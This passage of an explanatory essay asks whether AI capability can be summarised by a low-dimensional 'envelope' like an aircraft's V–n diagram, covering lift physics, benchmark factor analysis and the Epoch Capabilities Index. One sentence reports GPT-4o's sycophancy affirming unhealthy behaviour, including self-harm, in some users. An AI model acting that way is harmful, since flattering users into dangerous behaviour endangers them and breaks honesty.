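# Whether AI Capability Forms a Bounded, Low-Dimensional Envelope

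## What is a flight envelope, and what would an AI version need?

A flight envelope is the region of speed, altitude, load factor and related variables within which testing and analysis have shown an aircraft to be safe. Engineers usually draw it as a closed shape on a chart. The structure holds and the controls work as designed within this region, but beyond it the wing may stop producing enough lift, or something may break. Although an airliner has many parts that could fail, a handful of numbers define the flying limits its crew must respect.

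People who assess artificial intelligence would like to have something similar. Developers and governments already test AI systems before release. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of safety research from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, notes that these assessments decide whether systems costing billions of dollars go into use. Those decisions would be much easier if a few scores could show what a system can do and what harm it might cause. The aircraft case helps identify which facts about AI systems determine whether scores can do this.

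### The diagram of speed against load factor

Angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. Load factor is lift divided by weight, given in g. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, so the load factor is 1. In a level turn with the wings banked at 60 degrees, it is 2, because the wing must hold the aeroplane up and also pull it round the turn.

A wing gives more lift as its angle of attack increases, but only up to a critical angle. Past that angle the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift drops sharply, and the wing has stalled. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, puts the critical angle at roughly 16 to 20 degrees in its handbook for pilots, and stresses that a given aircraft always stalls at the same angle whatever its speed or weight. The stalling speed does vary, so a pilot who pulls back hard on the controls in a 100-knot dive can stall the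 wing well above its level-flight stalling speed.

The usual chart plots load factor (n) against airspeed (V) and goes by the name of V–n diagram. Its left edge follows from the lift equation:

L = ½ ρ V² S C_L

Here ρ is the density of the air, S is the wing area, and C_L is the lift coefficient, a number that depends mainly on the angle of attack. At the critical angle C_L reaches its maximum, so the most lift that a wing can give grows with the square of the speed. At the level-flight stalling speed, Vs, that maximum exactly equals the weight. At any other speed the greatest available load factor is therefore:

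n = (V / Vs)²

Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a university textbook chapter, gives the same relation in terms of stalling speed, which rises with the square root of the load factor.

A light aeroplane might stall at 60 knots in level flight and have a structural limit of 3.8 g, the standard figure for small aircraft in the US "normal" category.

| Speed (knots) | Greatest load factor the wing can produce | Effect of a hard pull on the controls |
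|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 g | The wing stalls |
| 85 | 2.0 g | The wing stalls |
| 104 | 3.0 g | The wing stalls |
| 117 | 3.8 g | The wing stalls just as the load reaches the limit |
| 130 | 4.7 g | The load passes the limit before the wing stalls |

Setting n to 3.8 gives a crossover speed of V = 60 × √3.8, or about 117 knots. Below that speed, the wing stalls before it can overload the airframe. Above it, the wing can produce more lift than the airframe can safely carry. Pilots call this the manoeuvring speed, and engineers also call it the corner speed because it marks the corner where the stall curve meets the structural limit.

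AOPA's *By The Book*, a column from the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the rest of the boundary. The top is a horizontal line at 3.8 g, and the bottom is another at −1.52 g. Above the top line the structure may bend permanently, though the rules require it to carry one and a half times the limit, or 5.7 g, before it breaks. A vertical line on the right marks the never-exceed speed. Beyond that speed the aircraft risks flutter, a vibration that can destroy a control surface faster than a pilot can react. The rules therefore cap the never-exceed speed at nine tenths of the design dive speed, a speed at which the manufacturer has shown the aircraft can dive without breaking up.

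Altitude adds another dimension, so a V–n diagram is one slice through a larger shape. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, a NASA study by Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, computed the safe region for a mid-sized jet at 15,000 and 30,000 feet. The region was smaller at the higher altitude because thinner air reduces both the lift and the thrust available.

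Test pilots fill in that shape gradually, which is called envelope expansion. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to fly supersonically without a loud boom, is a recent example. Its first fifteen flights went no further than Mach 0.95 (95% of the speed of sound) at 43,000 feet, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). On 12 June 2026 it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026).

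### Why a few variables are enough

It is not obvious that a few dimensions can describe a safe envelope. Lombaerts and colleagues note that, in full generality, the envelope is a set of combinations of everything the aircraft is doing and everything the pilot is commanding. Their jet model started as a nine-dimensional problem. They reduced it to two axes, airspeed and flight path angle, by separating the quantities that change slowly from those that change fast.

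Much of the simplicity comes from the physics of air. MIT OpenCourseWare's *F4*, a set of lecture notes on aerodynamics, lists six quantities that determine the lift on a wing section of given shape: angle of attack, air density, speed, the width of the wing from front to back, viscosity and the speed of sound. Dimensional analysis reduces these six inputs to three without any experiments. Lift and the six inputs make seven quantities, expressed in three basic units (mass, length and time), so the Buckingham Pi theorem allows the relation to be rewritten with 7 − 3 = 4 dimensionless numbers. These are the lift coefficient and the three numbers that determine it: the angle of attack, the Mach number and the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity.

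Lift coefficients are useful because an engineer can measure one in a wind tunnel and use it to predict lift at another speed, altitude and wing area. NASA's teaching page *lift coefficient* adds that the effects of viscosity and compressibility must match in the two cases.

Air also behaves smoothly over most of the range. Until close to the stall, the lift coefficient rises almost linearly with the angle of attack, so a team that has measured it at 4 and 8 degrees has good reason to trust its estimate at 6. The smoothness breaks down in places, such as at the stall and the onset of flutter, but engineers have theories about where those places are and set the limits short of them.

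The chart also has so few axes because it holds everything else fixed. AOPA explains that one aeroplane has a practically unlimited number of V–n diagrams, because the shape also depends on weight, the position of flaps and landing gear, whether the load falls evenly on both wings, and altitude. At 80% of its maximum weight, the example aeroplane's stalling speed falls to 60 × √0.8, or about 54 knots, and its crossover speed falls from 117 knots to about 105. A pilot who remembers the figure for full weight and pulls hard at 110 knots can then reach 4.2 g, which is over the limit.

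Other conditions that the chart omits are harder to write into a caption. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists surface roughness and air turbulence among the things that affect the aerodynamic coefficients, and ice changes the shape of the wing. The FAA also warns that the manoeuvring speed protects the structure only against one full movement of one control, about one axis, in smooth air. Repeated or combined movements can break an aircraft even below that speed. Many pilots had believed that the speed gave complete protection, and after American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in 2001, US regulators spelled out the restriction in a rule. Keeping an aircraft safe therefore requires both the chart and a list of things that the crew must not change, and that list has grown partly through accidents.

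### Benchmarks, capability and propensity

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training has turned them into assistants, or into agents that can carry out long tasks with software tools. Testers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, which Singapore AISI describes, ranks software tasks by how long they take a human professional, from seconds to hours, and measures how reliably a model completes them.

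A benchmark score measures performance, but people usually want to know about capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester prompted it badly, gave it no tools or cut it off too soon. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that bring out what a model can do. Singapore AISI therefore wants evaluation reports to record the system version, the test environment and the elicitation procedure. Without these details an AI score is hard to interpret, much like a V–n diagram that doesn't state the aircraft's weight.

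Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers scales for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving an opinion without the necessary information. The mathematics differs from that of capability. A system's chance of success rises as its ability exceeds the difficulty of the task, but for a propensity, each task has a lower and an upper limit, and the system does well when its tendency falls between them. For example, an investment adviser can fail by being too timid or too bold.

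*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which introduced this model, tested four propensities and found that systems with similar capability profiles differed predictably in performance according to their propensities. This finding needs some care because the experimenters set the level of each propensity through prompts. The gain from knowing a model's propensities also depended on the task. Romero and colleagues report that knowing its ultracrepidarianism helped on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage, but that many propensities are irrelevant to many tasks. The scales are also rough. When Romero and colleagues had an AI model re-rate 8,374 test items without seeing the intended limits, it recovered both limits exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one level on both for 83.2%. Even so, a chart of abilities alone leaves out propensities,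 which also affect results.

### Four conditions for an envelope

The aircraft case suggests four conditions that an AI envelope would have to meet.

1. Few variables. A small number of axes must account for most of what matters about the system.
2. A closed boundary. The region must have an edge on every side where danger lies, and there must be some reason why the system stays within it.
3. Smooth change between tested points. Results at the places where someone has tested must be a good guide to the places in between.
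4. Completeness. No serious danger may lie inside the boundary because of something left out of the axes.

An aircraft meets the first of these because of dimensional analysis and the fixed conditions in the caption. It meets the second because stalling, structural strength and engine thrust each set a limit. Smoothness comes from how air behaves away from the stall. Completeness is the weakest of the four even in aviation, as the manoeuvring speed example shows, and it does not follow from the others. A chart with two axes, a clear boundary and smooth contours can still omit a variable that causes fatal accidents, such as faulty flight-control software, which no V–n diagram includes.

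One difficulty with the comparison is that a V–n diagram shows the changing states of a single aircraft as it flies within the boundary, while a chart of benchmark scores normally shows each AI system as one dot that doesn't move as the system works. "Between tested points" can therefore mean either a new model whose scores lie between those of two older models or a new task that resembles two tasks already in the test. Smoothness between models would help to forecast the next model, but safety depends more on smoothness between tasks, because users keep bringing tasks that nobody has tested.

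### Who has borrowed the idea

In December 2023 Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, argued in *The Right Stuff for AI* that AI developers should learn from flight testing. He explained that testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design most, and work outwards until they have shown safe performance at the design limits. The results then become operating limits for ordinary crews. He recommended that AI developers likewise define an envelope covering where to use a system and how it may behave, with software limiters to enforce it or at least warn the operator.

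His claim was modest. He allowed that an AI's envelope may have more dimensions than an aircraft's, that it may keep moving if the system keeps learning, and that undesired behaviour may occur inside it. Those concessions concern, in order, the envelope's small number of variables, its closed boundary and its completeness. He offered the analogy as a source of good habits, such as testing on realistic tasks and testing again when conditions change. It works well for that purpose, but it gives no evidence that a few variables can describe an AI's abilities.

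Safety engineers also use the word "envelope" for AI systems. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrowed the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it lists the roads, weather and times of day for which the vehicle is fit. Such a domain would give an AI system its "safety envelope". She argued that general-purpose models had no such domain, and that their many possible applications made their risks intractable to evaluate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that the European aviation regulator now applies the concept to any AI-based system, but notes that these domains only approximate real conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes "envelope-constrained" safety claims, which hold only while a system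 stays inside a validated region and which require it to halt, degrade or hand over to a person when it leaves.

All of these proposals limit how a system is used. An operator can set such limits by restricting who may use a model, on what data and with what tools. A boundary based on measured ability is a bolder idea, because nobody can choose where it lies. It would have to be a fact about the system, discovered by testing.

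In late 2022, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA put AI software in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, within a literal flight envelope. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's existing safety system monitored more than 200 separate limits, far more than a two-axis chart can show. Whenever the aircraft approached one, the system disconnected the AI, steadied the aircraft and gave control to a human pilot. This required no understanding of the AI, because the software could endanger the aircraft only through speeds, attitudes and loads, which instruments could measure. But a language model produces text, code or advice, which can do harm in many ways, most of which no instrument measures.

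### Summarising is not bounding

Whether a few numbers can summarise what AI systems can do is a separate question from whether those numbers can put a bound on the harm. Weight is a good summary statistic across aeroplanes because it predicts wing size, runway length and fuel consumption quite well, but no regulator would certify a new aeroplane on its weight alone.

Let x stand for the variables on the axes and z for everything left off them, including the wording of the request, the tools available, the user's intentions, the model's propensities, and any unusual skill that no benchmark covers. A summary is good if x predicts performance with a small average error over the values of z that usually occur. A bound requires that harm stay below a chosen level for every x inside the region and every z that could realistically arise. One disastrous exception in a million cases barely affects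 the average error, but it refutes the bound. Strong evidence for a good summary therefore gives only limited support to a safety claim.

Testing also helps less with AI than with aircraft. When engineers load a wing to its limit on a ground rig and it holds, they learn something about every smaller load of the same kind. AI tests seldom allow such inferences. The worst behaviour that testers find in a model is only a lower bound on the worst it might do, as Singapore AISI puts it, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed the degree of sycophancy in its GPT-4o model, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Researchers can get closer to the true worst case by testing versions of a model without its trained refusals, giving it tools, or making small changes to its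 weights, but the result is still a lower bound.

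## Do benchmark scores reduce to a single number?

The first of the four conditions requires few variables. In the simplest case, a single number would predict how an AI system scores on any benchmark. The envelope would then have one axis, and progress could be plotted as a single line. Researchers mostly use principal component analysis and factor analysis to measure how closely a table of scores fits this case.

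### Compressing a table of scores

The table below shows the scores of five invented models on three invented benchmarks. The last column shows the single number that principal component analysis gives each model.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 65% | −1.22 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 70% | −1.22 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 60% | −1.22 |
| D | 50% | 60% | 75% | +1.22 |
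| E | 60% | 70% | 80% | +2.45 |

The analyst first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's mean from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The maths scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model A's 20% becomes (20 − 40) / 14.1 = −1.41. Its coding score of 50% is the mean, so it becomes 0, and its reading score becomes −0.71. Each benchmark now has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the total variance across the three benchmarks is 3.

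Every pair of benchmarks in this table has a correlation of 0.7. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores fit a rising straight line exactly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

The analyst then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would raise the variance. When all the correlations are equal, the best weights are equal too, at 1/√3 or about 0.577 each. Model A therefore gets 0.577 × (−1.41 + 0 − 0.71) = −1.22. Across the five models, this sum has a variance of 2.4, which is 80% of the total of 3. The next component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until no variance remains. Here the other two components account for 10% of the variance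 each.

Models D and E beat the rest at everything, and the first component, which accounts for 80% of the variance, captures that well. But it gives A, B and C the same score, −1.22, although A is the best of the three at coding, B at reading and C at maths. These differences are in the residuals, the parts of the benchmark scores that the component does not predict.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. In the simplest version, the standardised score of model i on benchmark j is:

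x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

Here g_i is the model's level on a hidden general factor, and λ_j, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The term e_ij covers everything specific to that model on that benchmark, including luck. If these specific terms are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings. All the correlations in the table are 0.7, so each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variance.

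The principal component reached 80% on the same data because a weighted sum of scores also picks up some of what is specific to individual benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) criticises principal components for this, arguing that they do not account for measurement error and so tend to overfit the benchmarks used and generalise less well to new ones. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable.

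The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, repeats the calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keeps only the factors that are larger than chance would produce. Five models would be far too few for this method, but real leaderboards have hundreds.

### How closely real benchmarks agree

Real benchmarks correlate about as strongly as the invented ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, ignoring the exact scores. The subject made surprisingly little difference. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

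Factor analysis also suggests that benchmark scores largely reduce to a single number. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also reports only positive correlations between benchmarks, though the correlation between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge is only 0.04.

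The share of variance that the first component explains depends on which benchmarks are included. It is only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used benchmarks created since 2023 and estimated the missing scores. The component's weights were still all positive, which makes it a kind of overall average, and the second component was much smaller.

Earlier generations of models showed a similar pattern, although the first of these studies found three factors rather than one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models released between May 2020 and January 2023 on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text), together explained 82% of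 the variance.

Those three factors were partly correlated, but models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (correlation −0.50). A single scale cannot easily represent a gain in one ability alongside a loss in another. The sample was small and the three-factor solution fitted it rather poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, so the exact number of factors is uncertain.

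Ilić and Gignac's 2024 paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of human intelligence. That contrast probably exaggerates how unified the models' abilities were, because nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and three of its knowledge tests had correlations of at least 0.98 with one another. Ilić and Gignac note that their narrow range of tests, which included nothing on spatial ability, may have inflated the general factor.

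A harder test is whether a few numbers can predict results that played no part in calculating them. In the same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*). The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. They then fitted a curve relating the three components to scores on a different task, using only weaker models, and checked it on stronger ones.

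With this method, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks from the results of weaker models. They also tried four tasks at which models had seemed to jump suddenly from near-random guessing to high scores. On one of these, unscrambling words, which was scored from 0 to 1, the mean squared error for the stronger models was 0.004, compared with 0.013 when they predicted from training compute. They registered their predictions in May 2024, before a further 20 models came out, and the curves fitted those models too. This is good evidence that a short list of numbers carries information about a model. However, three components, rather than one, worked best in most of the experiments, and coding skill had the greatest influence on the forecasts for agents.

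### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed attempt at a single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would make a model look strong if people had tested it only on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

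score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the predicted score is 50%.

The remaining symbol, α_b, is the slope of the curve, and it reflects how much the benchmark's questions differ in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the intuition. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark separates models sharply within a narrow range of capability and hardly at all outside it. If the questions run from easy to hard, it separates models less sharply over a wider range.

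The equation does not fix the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore choose one benchmark, a set of common-sense sentence puzzles called WinoGrande, and give it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Their predicted scores on WinoGrande are close, at σ(1.60) = 83% and σ(2.65) = 93%, because the puzzles are easy for both models. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, their predicted scores would be 3% and 65%.

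The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI stresses that the values mean nothing in isolation and have no maximum. A single value can correspond to very different scores on different benchmarks, even within one subject. GPT-5 mini, which has an ECI of about 142, scored 78% on a mock version of a US school mathematics contest and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's data.

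For their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of it was blank. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares benchmarks with each. The fit estimates about 250 numbers (a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark) from roughly five times as many scores.

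The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is impressive for such a simple equation, although the same scores were used to estimate the capabilities, which makes the fit look somewhat better than a forecast would. The estimated capabilities also correlated well (an R² of 0.85) with the length of the software tasks that models can complete, a measure outside the 38 benchmarks.

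Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had concentrated on different skills. They also say that capability is not really a single number, and that they assumed it was for simplicity. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering alongside its general index, which draws on 41 benchmarks.

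The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would count its questions twice and shift the models' estimated capabilities, even though no model had changed.

### Models released years apart

The models in these collections differ in age, and that alone can make benchmark scores correlate. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2022 at nearly everything, whether or not the abilities involved are related. Epoch AI raises this problem about its own correlations in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*.

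A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that among models released in the same year, ability at maths and ability at writing are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Developers work on both, however, so the average for each ability is 0 in the first year and 2, 4 and 6 in the next three. The same number of models comes out every year.

Pooling the four years gives an overall average of 3. The yearly averages lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from it, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Adding the variance of 1 within each year gives each ability a total variance of 6. The covariance, which measures how much the two abilities vary together, comes entirely from the yearly averages and is 5. The correlation is therefore 5 / 6, or 0.83. For two standardised variables with a positive correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variance, which here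 is 92%.

| Years pooled | Correlation between the abilities | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 50% |
| Two | 0.50 | 75% |
| Three | 0.73 | 86% |
| Four | 0.83 | 92% |

Any two unrelated variables would give the 50% in the top row. Three years of these imaginary models give a correlation of 0.73, the same as Epoch AI's median. The match is a coincidence, because the yearly step of 2 is made up, but it shows that a correlation of this size is not by itself evidence of a shared ability.

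Real progress is fast enough for this to matter. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is less than a year and a half of progress. A collection that spans several years contains many such gaps.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured the effect on a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis used the 96 entries (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Of the three factors Zhu extracted, the first explained 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505).

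Zhu then removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts and reran the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The estimated change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. With only one entry per model, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and fell by 24.1 points.

The same adjustment for release date would remove the correlation completely in the invented example, but in the real data exactly one factor still passed parallel analysis. Release date therefore probably inflates the general factor but does not create all of it. The adjustment may even remove too much, because the part of the score that tracks release date includes real improvement in newer models.

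The factor that remains after adjusting for release date may not be a single underlying ability either. Developers often release large and small versions of a model together, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and the larger one tends to win on most benchmarks. Differences in size, like differences in date, can therefore make scores on different benchmarks rise together. Most of the models that Ilić and Gignac studied had reached the leaderboard within a few months of one another, so age probably explains less of their general factor, but that factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in an older set of open models was largely a stand-in for size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. On the newer leaderboard,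 adjusting for training computation as well as date did not weaken the first factor any further, but Zhu could check this on only 58 models.

### Can a summary predict well whatever its cause?

Someone who only wants predictions can reply that the cause does not matter. Shoe size predicts reading level across a primary school because both rise with age, and a librarian who knew nothing else about the pupils would do well to use it. The ECI could likewise be useful even if it reflected a hundred unrelated abilities.

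Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts a model's benchmark scores. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven. The average accounted for 77% of the variation, while release date and model scale accounted for only 46%.

In the invented world, the abilities have only the year of release in common, so no average of other abilities could predict better than the year. The real average did much better than date and scale together, so it must carry other information about a model. Replacing the average with three factors raised the figure from 77% to 81%, but this modest gain depended on the statistical method, and the single number did better with methods based on decision trees.

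The reply holds when new cases resemble the old ones. A person can rely on a single index to chart progress over several years, or to guess how a typical new model will do on a familiar kind of benchmark, without knowing why the index works. Zhu's test also met this condition, because the eleven predictors usually included other benchmarks of work and tool use. Zhu did not hide all four of these benchmarks at once, so the test does not show how well the average predicts a kind of task that it leaves out.

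The reply is weaker for models of the same age. Within a single class, shoe size barely predicts reading ability. In the example of maths and writing, one ability predicts 69% of the variation in the other when all four years are pooled, but none of it within a single year. Real models released close together still differ in general strength, so less predictive power is lost, but their differences in particular skills matter more. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that other benchmarks might rank some of them differently. A company choosing between this month's models should therefore look at the separate benchmarks closest to its own work.

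The index also fails as a guide to what a model can do in a particular field if the developer trained it heavily in that field. The index has worked because most large developers have tried to improve many skills at once. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their domain, in which case the index would understate their ability there.

Even in favourable conditions, the errors are not small. Zhu's predictions from the average had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points on a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. This typical error does not limit how large the worst error can be.

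## How many separate abilities are there, and why do they rise together?

When Zhu predicted scores on work and tool-use benchmarks from an average of scores on the other benchmarks, about a quarter of the variation remained unexplained. If the unexplained part is only luck and measurement error, a second axis would add nothing. If it contains further abilities, the envelope needs more axes, and whether it is still low-dimensional depends on how many.

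### What the first component leaves out

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that the first component of his benchmark scores explains about half the variance. The second component is only just larger than random numbers would produce. Its largest positive weights are on benchmarks that test models as agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42), which imitates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), in which the model operates a computer. Its largest negative weights are on video understanding (−0.35), another visual test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model therefore scores highly on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general level.

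A colleague of Burnham's recognised Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in the results. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component measures something other than general strength. The statistical evidence for it is weak, because it barely passes the test against chance and Burnham had to fill gaps in the table with the scores of similar models. But it fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, which makes a fluke less likely.

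Models may also have become less alike over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, published in April 2026, David Krakauer divided models into four eras and calculated the first component's share of the variance in each, using benchmarks for general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. The share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers were mostly building larger versions of similar systems. It fell to 80% over the next six months and to 64% after that, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering.

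The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is very weak evidence. Krakauer's parallel analysis shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, and the first component explained more than 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often.

Adding a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, gives better evidence of a decline. With it included, the share fell from 92% for the models of 2023 and early 2024 to 77% for those of mid-2024, with seven models in each group. The sample is still small, and the fall may have another explanation. Krakauer points out that a benchmark stops separating models once they all approach full marks, which would weaken its correlations with other benchmarks. No second component passed parallel analysis in any of the groups he could test.

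Krakauer also argues that skills trade off against one another once the general factor is removed. When he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing the component produces most of this pattern by arithmetic alone. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the remainders have equal variance, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, even if no skill comes at the expense of another.

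The individual correlations are more informative than that average. Competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and coding (0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80).

Much larger samples exist for open models, which anyone can download. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, using their answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. It compared six possible structures, shown below. Misfit measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. The last column gives the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

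| Structure | Hidden variables | Misfit | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 6 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 1 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General ability acting through six benchmark abilities | 7 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 6 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General ability plus six unrelated ones | 7 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus six correlated ones | 7 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

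The most flexible structure, in the last row, has the lowest misfit but predicts new answers poorly, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general ability plus six unrelated ones. In that structure, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P(correct) = σ(a g + c s − b)

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its extra ability on the question's benchmark, and b is the question's difficulty. The numbers a and c measure how much the question depends on each ability, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. One general ability alone predicts well, at 0.90. Six unrelated abilities predict better, but they don't explain why the benchmarks correlate.

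The benchmarks' names only roughly indicate what the extra abilities are. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well, and some pairs of questions had correlations that none of the six structures explained. The extra abilities and noise matter most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability alone, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Many entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample is much less varied than 4,000 separately trained systems would be.

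### Eight factors, four axes and eighteen scales

A wider range of tests tends to produce more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising news, detecting paraphrases and answering medical questions, and extracted eight factors, with labels such as long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The groupings did not always follow subject matter. A test on legal contracts and a test on paraphrases in the news belonged to the same factor, perhaps because both were fairly easy.

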